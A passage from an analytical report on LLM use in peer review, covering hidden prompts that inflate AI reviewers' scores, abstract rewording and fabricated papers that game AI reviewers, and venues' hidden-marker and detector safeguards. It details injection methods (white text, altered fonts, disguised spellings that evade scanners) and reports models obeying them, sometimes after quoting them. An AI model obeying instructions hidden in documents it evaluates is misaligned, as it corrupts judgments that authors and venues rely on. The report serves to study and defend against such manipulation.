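| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Several of the models with 100% acceptance rates accepted almost every paper even without the request. Mistral Medium's rate could rise by only one percentage point, so its result is almost no evidence of whether the request worked. GPT-5 mini's result is more informative, because it had accepted only about half of the papers without the request. The paper's abstract reports an acceptance rate of over 95% without any request "in many models", but its results show this for only two of the ten.

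The requests for low scores avoid this problem, since a model that accepts nearly everything can still lower its scores a lot. Five of the ten models went from accepting most papers to accepting none, so a single sentence can decide some models' verdicts, whatever the paper contains.

Three models barely reacted to either request, but they were also bad at following the reviewing instructions. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were not on ICLR's scale. Their resistance may just be a general failure to follow instructions, in which case it isn't much of a safeguard against manipulation.

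### Why similar prompts get different results

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate a reviewer who is short of time. They asked four researchers to write the request they would give a chatbot, then uploaded 26 rejected ICLR papers to ChatGPT by hand. With their most effective hidden prompt, GPT-4o's average score rose from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10. In a smaller test on two papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 7.23 to at most 8.19.

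They also tested five concealed prompts that other authors had put in real preprints, and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o. They suggest that these prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request, while their own prompts were written to look like part of it. But they tried the five prompts on only two papers, both of which GPT-4o already scored at about 8, so the result is weak evidence that the prompts were harmless, especially with other models.

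Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. They took 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, added a prompt very similar to those in the preprints, and had GPT-5 mini review them. The average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21, and no paper got a perfect score. More specific instructions worked better. An instruction to give a perfect score worked for 30% of papers, as did an instruction to mention only one weakness. The older GPT-4o mini followed these two instructions for 57% and 81% of papers, respectively.

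GPT-5 mini was easy to manipulate in Keuper's experiment but fairly resistant in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The wording of the hidden text and the reviewing instructions may explain some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, which may have made its scores harder to raise. Keuper described the scoring scale and warned the model that ICLR is selective. But varying the instructions did not protect GPT-4o. Collu and colleagues tested each of their hidden prompts with four different review requests, and the prompts meant to raise scores worked every time.

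### Are newer models harder to fool?

Some newer models are harder to manipulate, but not all are. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, using one hidden instruction similar to the best-known one. An altered font made the page display harmless words while the file contained the instruction. For each model, the study measured how many of the papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 received at least an 8 with the instruction added. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for half of the models.

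| Model | Version from | Low-scored papers raised to 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to manipulate between 2024 and 2026, while Google's smaller models remained easy to manipulate. GPT-5.4 is a harsh reviewer that gave at least 88% of papers less than 8 in the first place, which makes an 8 harder to reach. But the hidden instruction raised its score by any amount for only 7% to 13% of the low-scored papers, so most of its resistance seems real.

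A model that ignores one well-known instruction may still obey another. Li, Xiong and colleagues tried different wordings on Gemini 3 Flash and found that the weaker ones had little effect, while the strongest almost completely controlled the result. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to write manipulative text tailored to each paper. They report that this text also worked on GPT-5.4. None of these studies tested a model released after May 2026.

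### Can a venue remove hidden instructions?

The most direct defence is to make sure the LLM reads only what a person can see. Software can do this by turning each page into an image and reading the words from that, which leaves out white or microscopic text. In Keuper's tests, hidden text reached ChatGPT and two programs that extract text from the PDF file, but not Google's Gemini website or a tool that read the pages as images. Reviewers can't rely on Gemini to exclude hidden text, though, because Collu and colleagues found that it could read theirs.

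Reading pages as images would defeat the altered font, since the page displays only harmless words, but nobody would learn that the author had tried to cheat. It also introduces errors, and an author could still use lettering so faint that people overlook it but software reads it.

A venue could also extract the text from the file and compare it with the words on the page. This would reveal both white text and altered fonts. Murray's tool for finding concealed prompts makes this comparison, but only where it finds a suspicious phrase. Collu and colleagues showed how an author could avoid such a search by disguising the spelling of key words. When they disguised a prompt that asked GPT-4o to put telltale letters in its review, it still worked 79% of the time, down from 93%. The test covered only two papers, but it suggests that a venue should compare the whole text instead of looking for particular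 phrases. The hidden prompts also got through when Collu and colleagues tried ChatPDF, a service that extracts the text in its own way.

Another defence is to get the LLM to treat the paper as something to judge and not as a source of instructions. Asking it to look for hidden instructions is unreliable. In one example from *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), the LLM found the hidden instruction, quoted it, and still gave the paper 10 out of 10. In another, a DeepSeek model reported no hidden instruction and raised its score from 8 to 10. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the check fails.

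Training the model may work better. Xin and colleagues trained two models against each other. An attacker learned to write text that raised the reviewer's score, and the reviewer learned to write the same review it would have written without that text. They repeated this so that the reviewer kept facing new attacks. They trained on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested the reviewer on 1,286 ICLR papers. They report that it accepted fewer manipulated papers than the untrained version did, and that its rankings were closer to human scores than those produced with other defences. They also report that it didn't mark down authors for writing confidently.

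This kind of training protects only models that the venue controls, not the ordinary chatbots to which some reviewers privately upload papers. Most people who hid prompts in their papers seem to have been targeting those chatbots. The venue can protect both kinds of model by removing hidden text before it sends out the papers.

### Rewording the abstract

Authors can get a better AI review without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of each conference paper's text. An LLM wrote several versions, an AI reviewer scored the paper with each one, and the best-scoring version became the starting point for the next round. The process took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

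The study tested three kinds of rewording. The first had to keep the meaning exactly the same, the second was a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI.

To test each attack, the researchers collected eight AI reviews of the paper with its original abstract and eight with the reworded one. They counted the attack as successful if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). At least one of the three rewordings succeeded for about 38% of papers. The success rate was over 50% for papers that the AI had originally rated below 4 out of 10, and under 30% for those it had rated between 4 and 7.

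The 38% is stronger evidence than the study's looser figure of over 60%, which counts any rise in the average score. If rewording had no effect and scores varied only by chance, the original abstract would have a higher average than all three new ones a quarter of the time. At least one new abstract would therefore beat it up to 75% of the time. Under the stricter test behind the 38%, chance would produce a false success in three attempts for at most about 14% of papers. The 38% is well above that, though some of those successes may be due to luck.

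Successful attacks raised scores on a ten-point scale by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 mini. These averages exclude papers where the attack failed. If those papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be about half a point for Gemini and a third of a point for GPT. An author can't tell in advance whether an attack will work, but at $1 per attempt there is little reason not to try.

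The attack was much weaker on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*. New abstracts worked for four of them with Gemini and one with GPT, and one in 20 is about what chance would produce. These papers were roughly twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller share of the text.

The researchers assumed that the new abstracts did not make the papers better, but they had no human experts compare the two versions. Some of the new abstracts may have explained the work more clearly, which would justify a higher presentation score. The soundness and contribution scores rose by more than the presentation score, and those increases are harder to justify because the experiments and results were the same.

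When *Review Arcade* (2026) let LLMs make superficial edits to papers, the overall score rose for 36% of them. As in the earlier "paper laundering" experiments, these gains required no new results.

A filter for hidden text can't stop this, because the whole abstract is visible. A ban would also be difficult to enforce, because the abstract looks like the product of ordinary editing. Authors have always rewritten their abstracts to please reviewers, and many now use an LLM to polish them. An editor who sees only the final version can't know how many others the author tested on an AI reviewer.

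Using several models offers some protection. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had a different model review the reworded papers, or gave the same model different reviewing instructions, the attacks generally succeeded less often, but successful attacks produced gains about as large as before. An author who knows that a venue uses several models could choose wording that gets good reviews from all of them. The researchers expect this to make the attack stronger, but they did not test it.

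A venue could also have its AI reviewer read the paper without the abstract, or with an abstract written by the venue's own software. Neither study tried this. It would block an attack limited to the abstract, but the author could reword the introduction instead.

### Papers about experiments that never happened

An author can also invent the research. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote complete machine learning papers without running any experiments, making up the data and drawing figures from them. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores.

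To decide which scores counted as acceptance, they first had the same three models review 200 real ICLR submissions. They then chose two thresholds. With the strict one, the models would accept about the same share of real submissions as the conference did (32%). The looser one was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of being accepted by humans.

| What the fabricated papers did | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold |
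| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67% | 82% |
| Displayed elaborate but invented statistics | 54% | 70% |
| Looked especially polished and consistent | 44% | 59% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% |
| Chose only flattering comparisons | 32% | 49% |
| All of these together | 52% | 69% |

Even the least successful kind of fabricated paper did as well as real submissions under the strict threshold, and the most successful kind did about twice as well. This is partly because a fabricated paper can report whatever results would most impress a reviewer, while real experiments often produce modest or messy ones.

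The models sometimes flagged problems with a paper but gave it a good score anyway. When o3 flagged a concern about a paper's integrity, it scored the paper high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the kind of fake. The other two models rarely flagged such concerns.

Jiang and colleagues then told the models to check for fabrication as part of the review. On a new set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share of papers in which they raised an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% under the strict threshold. Some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were real, but the check did not make the models stricter.

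The models were little better than chance at detecting fabricated papers. They classified 45% to 67% of the papers correctly, depending on the model and the instructions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best result came from o3, which flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. If one submission in 100 were fabricated, fewer than one in 50 of o3's flags would be right.

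The researchers recommend that a venue not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The flag would then count even if the model that raised it still gave the paper a high score. With a detector like this one, however, senior reviewers would have to check almost half of all honest papers.

Checking the data and code is the more promising defence, because a paper's text can be consistent and still describe an experiment that nobody ran. Jiang and colleagues deliberately left this out and gave their AI reviewers only the paper. Requiring code would make fabrication more work, but an LLM can also write code that turns invented data into the invented results. A convincing check would require rerunning the experiment or establishing where the data came from. That is feasible for a small machine learning experiment, but much harder for one that took months of computing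 time or involved human subjects.

It is also unclear whether AI reviewers are easier to fool than people, since no human reviewers read the fabricated papers. Human reviewers miss most planted errors and usually trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe. The three AI reviewers are from 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool.

### Would an inflated review change the decision?

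Li, Zhang and colleagues write that inflated AI reviews could turn some rejections into acceptances. This is plausible, but they measured only the AI's scores. No area chairs or editors took part in their experiment or in the others described here.

How much an inflated score matters depends on how the venue uses it. Suppose a paper has four reviewers, each with a 20% chance of submitting an LLM-written review, which is close to Pangram's estimate for ICLR 2026. The paper then has a 59% chance of getting at least one such review, but only an 18% chance of getting two or more. If a reworded abstract raises one of the four scores by 1.31 points, the paper's average rises by about a third of a point. That could get a borderline paper accepted, but it would seldom change the outcome for a paper that the other three reviewers wanted to reject.

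A concealed prompt can have a larger effect. If it raises one of four scores from 3 to 10, the average rises by 1.75 points. But an area chair who reads the reviews will probably question a perfect score next to three low ones. An author might therefore gain more from a modest increase that nobody notices.

The risk is greatest when a venue uses one AI system to decide which papers human reviewers see. The author then has to influence only one reviewer, and no other opinions offset its judgment. A false rejection or acceptance at this stage would also be hard to discover, because no human would have read the paper.

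Studies of ordinary AI use give mixed evidence about how much AI reviews influence decisions. At ICLR 2024, papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted slightly more often than similar papers without one, but ICML's 2026 randomized trial of its two LLM policies found no such increase. Neither study included manipulated reviews, which may be more one-sided. A direct test would be to give area chairs the same papers and human reviews, randomly add either a normal or an inflated AI review, and compare their decisions.

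A venue can reduce the risk by asking its AI system for comments but no score, as AAAI does. Authors could still try to influence the comments. The hidden instruction telling GPT-5 mini to report only one weakness worked in 30% of reviews, and an area chair reading such a review cannot tell which criticisms are missing.

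## What safeguards have venues adopted, and do they work?

Most large venues now limit how reviewers may use LLMs, but they can enforce only some of these limits. ICML's hidden markers, the best-documented safeguard so far, exposed 506 reviewers in 2026 who had used an LLM after agreeing not to. The markers were very unlikely to flag anyone by coincidence, but they probably missed most of the people who broke the rule. Rules about LLMs also can't guarantee good reviews, because people can write careless reviews without an LLM.

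### What reviewers may do with an LLM

Venues differ mainly in which tasks a reviewer may give to an LLM and whether the LLM may read the paper. The table compares three conferences with two publishers, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and Nature Portfolio, and with one research funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Venue or funder | What reviewers may use an LLM for | May the LLM read the paper? |
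| --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2026, no-LLM policy | Nothing, apart from LLM features in ordinary search and grammar tools | No |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding the paper and related work, polishing the review | Yes, if the tool protects privacy |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Help with some papers, from the conference's own LLM | Only the conference's own LLM |
| ICLR 2026 | Most tasks, if the reviewer discloses the use | Only if the paper stays confidential |
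| ACM | Polishing the review | No |
| Nature Portfolio | Polishing the review | Yes, but not "unsecured or public" tools |
| NIH (2023 notice) | Nothing | No |

The publishers' rules come from a comparison by Kim and colleagues, who also found complete bans at several other conferences, including the large computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the NIH notice, which bans AI use for both analysing a proposal and writing the critique.

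NeurIPS has different rules for different tracks. NeurIPS (2026) tells main-track reviewers to use only the conference's LLM, and only on papers where it is allowed, although The Transmitter reports that they could still use chatbots for background research. NeurIPS bans LLMs in reviewing altogether for the evaluations and datasets track. Because the rules vary so much, some reviewers will break one by mistake.

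ICLR relies on disclosure. Reviewers must report any use of an LLM, even for polishing, and area chairs must do the same for their meta-reviews. Disclosure can help an area chair decide how far to trust a review, but only if the reviewer is honest and specific. A reviewer who writes only "I used an LLM" might have used it to correct punctuation or to come up with a criticism. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could report, for example, that an LLM helped check a particular theorem.

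AAAI's best-known safeguards apply to the AI reviews it supplies. It labelled them and left out scores. It also promised to have a person check every AI output, according to CSPaper's *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*. Spending even five minutes on each of the 22,977 AI reviews would have taken more than 1,900 hours, so any checks were probably brief. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents wanted ICML to try labelled AI reviews in some form, and 30% were against it.

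### Keeping unpublished papers confidential

A reviewer who gives a manuscript to a chatbot may expose unpublished work to the chatbot's provider. Under its permissive policy, ICML therefore allowed only "privacy-compliant" tools, whose providers limit how long they keep data and do not train models on it. Reviewers could use a university subscription, a personal one with training switched off, or a model they ran themselves.

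In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) admit that the conference cannot realistically enforce this rule. The later survey does not show how well reviewers complied. Where reviewers specified their kind of access, 59% of the tools they named were standard versions, and whether these met the rule depended on the user's settings.

NeurIPS avoids some of this uncertainty by choosing the tool that reviewers use. Authors and reviewers must both consent before a paper enters its experiment with LLM-assisted review. It replaces names with random codes in its logs, so the logs can show how reviewers use an LLM without identifying anyone who misuses it.

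### Penalties for authors who hide prompts

Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a concealed prompt in one paper is grounds for desk-rejecting all of an author's submissions, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it. ICML also keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other venues that ask.

ICML's wider penalty gives co-authors a strong reason to check the final file, which might have prevented the earlier case in which an author added a prompt without consulting colleagues. But someone could also have several unrelated papers rejected because of a line of white text they never saw. I expect most of the deterrent effect would remain if ICML rejected only the paper with the prompt and applied the wider penalty only to authors who knew about it.

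ICML defines prompt injection as text inserted to manipulate LLMs, "for instance, to obtain a favorable review". Taken literally, this definition also covers neutral prompts that only expose a reviewer's use of an LLM. ICML had accepted such prompts in 2025.

ICLR treats a prompt hidden in a paper as attempted collusion. If the prompt works, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer responsible, because the author asked for a positive review and the reviewer submitted one. It holds reviewers responsible for everything they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it. The rule therefore covers reviewers who never noticed the hidden text, although collusion normally means an agreement to cheat. Either the author or the reviewer could have their own papers desk-rejected.

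Journals can also act after publication, as Taylor & Francis did when it retracted the biomechanics article.

These penalties do little about authors who tune their visible text to get favorable reviews from an LLM, a practice NeurIPS calls a "gray zone". NeurIPS warns reviewers who use its LLM that some authors may have done this, partly to protect authors who wrote for human readers.

### Why ICML offered two policies

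As ICML's organisers planned the 2026 conference, some senior researchers told them that complete bans, like the one in 2025, were unrealistic. Others warned that reviewers who hand their work to an LLM write worse reviews and lose authors' trust.

The organisers then surveyed past reviewers. Their first questionnaire, which 150 people answered, offered two policies that both allowed some LLM use, and several respondents asked why a ban was not an option. The organisers added that option and sent the new version to 500 other reviewers, 74 of whom replied. About 40% strongly preferred to review under the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required the ban for reviews of their own papers. In answer to another question, about 40% said they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they could not use an LLM to help with writing.

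Applying either policy to everyone would therefore have upset many people, so ICML let authors require the ban or allow either policy, and reviewers stated their own preference. Authors who required the ban had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. Each reviewer worked under one policy for every paper they reviewed.

When authors actually had to choose, 29.4% of papers required the ban, far fewer than the survey had suggested. The survey's sample of 74 gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so chance alone does not explain the gap. People with strong views on LLMs may have been more likely to answer the survey. Authors may also have cared more about having to follow the ban themselves once the choice was real.

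The main benefit of having two policies is that authors can refuse to have an LLM read their work. ICML only partly provided this protection. Among papers whose authors had required the ban on LLMs, the detector Pangram classed 50.6% of reviews as human-written. The share was 59.0% for reviewers who had preferred the ban and 47.4% for those who had accepted either policy and worked under the ban. Choosing the rule may have made reviewers more willing to follow it, or those who chose it may have disliked LLMs more.

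The permissive policy also had a drawback. Agarwal and colleagues point out that once a conference lets reviewers polish their text with an LLM, it can no longer use certain AI-text detectors to find violations. For reviewers under the ban, ICML chose a detection method that does not depend on writing style.

### How the hidden markers worked

Hidden markers use the same trick as an author's concealed prompt, but they ask for telltale phrases instead of praise. Agarwal and colleagues describe how ICML used them:

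1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, which a human reader would not see, telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
3. Software searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases belonging to the paper.
4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

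In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

ICML based its method on the work of Rao and colleagues, who tested three kinds of marker: a set of opening words, a rare technical term and an invented citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". When the instruction to add the invented citation was in white text, the LLMs included it in about 98.6% of their reviews. More than 94% of marked reviews kept the marker after another LLM paraphrased them. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions less often.

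### Why false matches were so unlikely

AI-text detectors rely on style, so they may repeatedly flag an innocent person who writes like an LLM. ICML's method avoids this problem because the organisers choose each paper's phrases at random. A reviewer may naturally use some phrases from the dictionary, but is no more likely to use the ones assigned to a particular paper than any others.

Suppose there are *N* possible markers and a human-written review happens to contain *m* of them. Since the organisers drew the paper's marker at random, the chance that it is one of those *m* is *m*/*N*. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a conference with *R* human-written reviews, the chance of even one false match is therefore at most

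(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ᵣ)/*N*

where the sum runs over all *R* reviews. This limit holds however people write, because it uses the phrases that actually appear in their reviews and needs no guess about how often people use them.

At ICML, each marker was a pair of phrases, and 170,000 phrases make about 14.5 billion pairs. If every review contained eight phrases from the dictionary, that would be 28 pairs per review, or about 1.5 million pairs in the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Dividing 1.5 million by 14.5 billion gives about 1 in 10,000, the figure ICML reports. The eight phrases are an assumption, but ICML could have arrived at its figure this way. With only one phrase per paper, the same assumption would give an average of 2.5 false matches across those reviews.

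This 1 in 10,000 applies to all the reviews together. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human-written reviews, it would make about five false accusations in 53,000 reviews on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

Rao and colleagues also had to replace the usual way of testing many reviews at once, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of reviews. If a conference with 10,000 reviews accepts a 5% chance of making any false accusation, each review has to meet a standard of 1 in 200,000. But there are only about 110,000 possible invented citations, so even a perfect match can't meet that standard, and the test would never flag anyone. Their method instead counts the possible markers across all the reviews. If there are too many, it sets aside the reviews or phrases responsible before anyone looks at which markers the organisers drew. When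 they ran it on more than 10,000 real reviews of papers without markers, it flagged none.

The calculation covers only coincidence, not other errors such as mistakes in matching files to reviewers or a reviewer copying the hidden text by accident. The human check should catch some of these cases. ICML also reports that some of the reviewers it caught wrote to the organisers to admit breaking the rule.

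### Who the markers caught

ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM, and deleted those reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

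The penalty was uneven. The other 108 reviewers broke the same rule but lost no paper, because they were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. Co-authors on the 497 papers lost their submissions because one person on each paper had broken the rule. If those papers were typical, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them.

Enforcement also made more work for area chairs, who had to find replacements for some of the deleted reviews. It wasted reviewers' work too, because some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews.

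### What the markers missed

The markers flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. Roughly 11,000 people, about 63% of all reviewers, worked under the ban, and the 506 who were caught made up about 4.5% of that group. By comparison, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered ICML's survey admitted using an LLM.

The survey left out those 506 reviewers. If 22.5% of the remaining reviewers also broke the ban, then about 26% of all reviewers did, and the markers caught roughly one violator in six. The share caught was probably lower, because some respondents may not have admitted breaking the ban.

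The other violators did not necessarily all have an LLM write their reviews. A reviewer who pastes in only their own text for polishing never shows the LLM the paper, so the LLM never reads the hidden instruction. A reviewer who uploads the paper, asks some questions and then writes the review alone may leave no marker either. The method works best on reviewers who upload the paper and paste the LLM's answer into the form. This is arguably the most serious misuse, because the reviewer may have contributed no judgement.

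It protects confidentiality less well, because a reviewer who uploads a manuscript only to ask questions exposes it just as much as one who requests a full review, but is far less likely to be caught.

Reviewers could also avoid detection by removing the phrases or the instruction, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, but those who were caught had an average of 1.6 flagged. They may have used an LLM for only some of their reviews, or edited the markers out of the others without realising what they were.

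The same search flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or about 2.9%. This was more than ICML found under the ban, but it penalised none of these reviewers. Some had probably broken the rule against having an LLM write the review. Others may have attached the paper when they asked an LLM to polish their review, which was allowed, and ICML could not use the markers to tell the two apart. A complete ban is easier to enforce here because any use of an LLM breaks it.

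Hidden markers may not work for much longer. Several respondents to the survey praised ICML's method but called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models can get around it. Measures that protect AI reviewers from authors' concealed prompts would also weaken the venue's markers, because an LLM that ignores hidden instructions, or reads each page as an image, will usually ignore or miss both the prompts and the markers.

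### Do traps damage trust?

NeurIPS also hid markers in its papers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for the conference, saw some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents. He assumed the authors had put it there and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online.

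The conference had thus put honest authors at risk of a misconduct complaint. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the hidden text not to penalise the papers, but others may have marked a paper down without asking.

The NeurIPS organisers would not discuss the markers in detail, saying that this would make the markers less effective. But they could have announced that they were using markers and kept the wording secret. ICML caught hundreds of people with its markers even though the method was public, so an announcement might not have made NeurIPS's markers much less effective.

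Auer also objects to setting a trap that presumes bad faith, and argues that a conference cannot build a healthy culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the system.

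Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that the method is "viable and feasible" and had "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of copied AI reviews. This is his impression, not a survey result, and people who approved may have been more likely to tell him so.

The objection about trust seems weaker at ICML than at NeurIPS, because ICML's reviewers could ask for the permissive policy and those under the ban had explicitly agreed to it. Authors also have to trust reviewers with their unpublished work, and they have little reason to if nobody checks whether reviewers follow the rule. Still, a reviewer who has followed every rule may reasonably dislike finding a trap in the paper.

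It is less clear how well NeurIPS's markers protect reviewers from false accusations. The reported phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a human could easily write. That is harmless if the conference drew the phrases at random for each paper, as ICML did. But Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and if the phrases were also the same, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply. Shah had shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, so the phrases may well have varied. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviewers it caught with the markers.

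### Detectors as leads and as proof

When people complained in November 2025 about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR used AI-text detectors to decide which ones to examine first. It then had area chairs and senior area chairs look for concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references. Authors could send the chairs evidence confidentially. ICLR could desk-reject the submissions of reviewers responsible for such faults.

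This is a sensible way to use an imperfect detector. Flagging an honest review takes up some of an area chair's time, but it should not get the reviewer's own paper rejected. The approach also targets a harm more directly than a ban does, because an invented reference misleads the reader whether a person or an LLM invented it.

Checking the reviews is the weak point. Pangram had classed 15,899 of that year's ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, and ICLR allowed only a week or two for the whole process. An area chair can quickly confirm that a reference doesn't exist, but showing that a criticism is wrong takes time and expertise. A vague review may contain nothing false. Detectors also don't find bad reviews that people wrote themselves, so those receive less scrutiny unless an author complains.

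ICLR promised to report on the papers it rejected and the reviewers at fault. To judge how useful the detectors were, one would need to know what share of flagged reviews had serious faults, and what share of a random sample of unflagged reviews did.

The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, relied much more heavily on the detector. The track required authors to write the text largely themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The organisers ran Pangram on about 970 submissions, divided into passages of roughly 100 words. They desk-rejected 178 papers, 77 of them on the score alone, because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text (NeurIPS, 2026). The other 101 had lower scores but also other grounds for suspicion, such as a declaration by the authors that they had used no AI.

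A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%. Their authors could appeal by providing a version history showing what they had written before using AI. There was ordinarily no appeal for the 77 papers with the highest scores, although a version history could have exposed a mistake in those cases too.

The organisers first tested the detector, Pangram, on passages from ten older papers that an LLM had edited in various ways. It flagged none of the permitted edits, but with ten passages, the true error rate for a given kind of edit could still be as high as 26%. The organisers' threshold offers some protection, since a few stray errors would not push a whole paper to 90%, but it offers less if the detector consistently misclassifies one person's writing style.

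The organisers also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or higher. This is better evidence, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or about 18 papers in a track of this size. The test also doesn't show how the detector treats papers that people wrote and then had an LLM copy-edit in full, as the rules allowed. The organisers were probably right about most of the papers they penalised, but a detector's score is weak grounds for a penalty without appeal.

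### Judging the review instead of the tool

ICML did not judge the quality of the 795 reviews that its markers exposed. Some may have been useful, and many of the reviews that passed were surely poor. In ICML's randomized trial, area chairs rated reviews under the ban about the same as, or slightly lower than, reviews under the permissive policy. Better enforcement of a ban would help keep a promise to authors, but there is little evidence so far that it would improve the reviews they receive.

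Venues also have rules that apply whether or not a reviewer used AI. At NeurIPS, late reviewers lose access to the reviews of their own papers until they finish, or until two days before the end of the rebuttal period. The conference may also reject the submissions of grossly negligent reviewers. ICML can impose the same penalty for low-quality reviews, and it rewards its best reviewers with free registration.

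Many respondents to ICML's survey argued that conferences should hold reviewers responsible for what they submit and stop trying to police LLM use. Respondents also asked for fewer papers per reviewer and better matching of papers to reviewers, since people with too many papers, or papers outside their field, have more reason to rely on an LLM. These changes might reduce rule-breaking and careless reviewing, but the growth in submissions makes lighter workloads hard to achieve.

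Rules about review quality work only if someone can recognise a bad review. An area chair can spot a placeholder or a rude comment, but the most harmful failure may not be visible in the review. A reviewer who misses a broken proof can still write a detailed, polite and well-organised review, with or without an LLM. Planting flaws in papers would reveal such failures, but it would also take up reviewers' time and set them another kind of trap.

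## What is at stake for AI safety research?

Much research on AI safety never goes through formal peer review, and the checks it does get are uneven. AI-written papers and reviews have already reached one of the field's main workshops. A new journal aims to review more carefully by paying its reviewers and letting them use AI freely. AI reviewers may also pose some risks specific to safety research, but the arguments for this are based mostly on inference.

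### Where safety research gets checked

The table lists the main places where safety research appears. The criticisms in the first four rows come from the founders of the Alignment journal, who have some reason to stress other venues' faults because they are launching an alternative.

| Where the work appears | Who checks it | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional journals | Reviewers chosen by an editor | Slow, and often unfamiliar with the field |
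| Machine learning conferences | A limited pool of reviewers, many of them authors | Rushed, and more interested in performance than understanding |
| Workshops | Reviewers recruited by the organisers | Poor filters, and no formal publication |
| Preprints, technical reports and the Alignment Forum | Anyone who chooses to comment | Close scrutiny for a few popular pieces and little for the rest |
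| Company risk reports | The company, and sometimes an outside evaluator | The evaluator depends on the company for access |

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post work on making AI systems behave as people intend and comment on each other's posts. A post there can get expert criticism much sooner than a conference paper can. But if nobody has criticised a post, readers can't tell whether it is sound or no expert has read it closely.

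Some parts of the field also lack agreed standards for reviewers to apply. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, has no standard system for auditing experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods were too inconsistent to compare. A reviewer who saw only one of those papers could reasonably have approved it.

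### Reviewing a company's report on its own models

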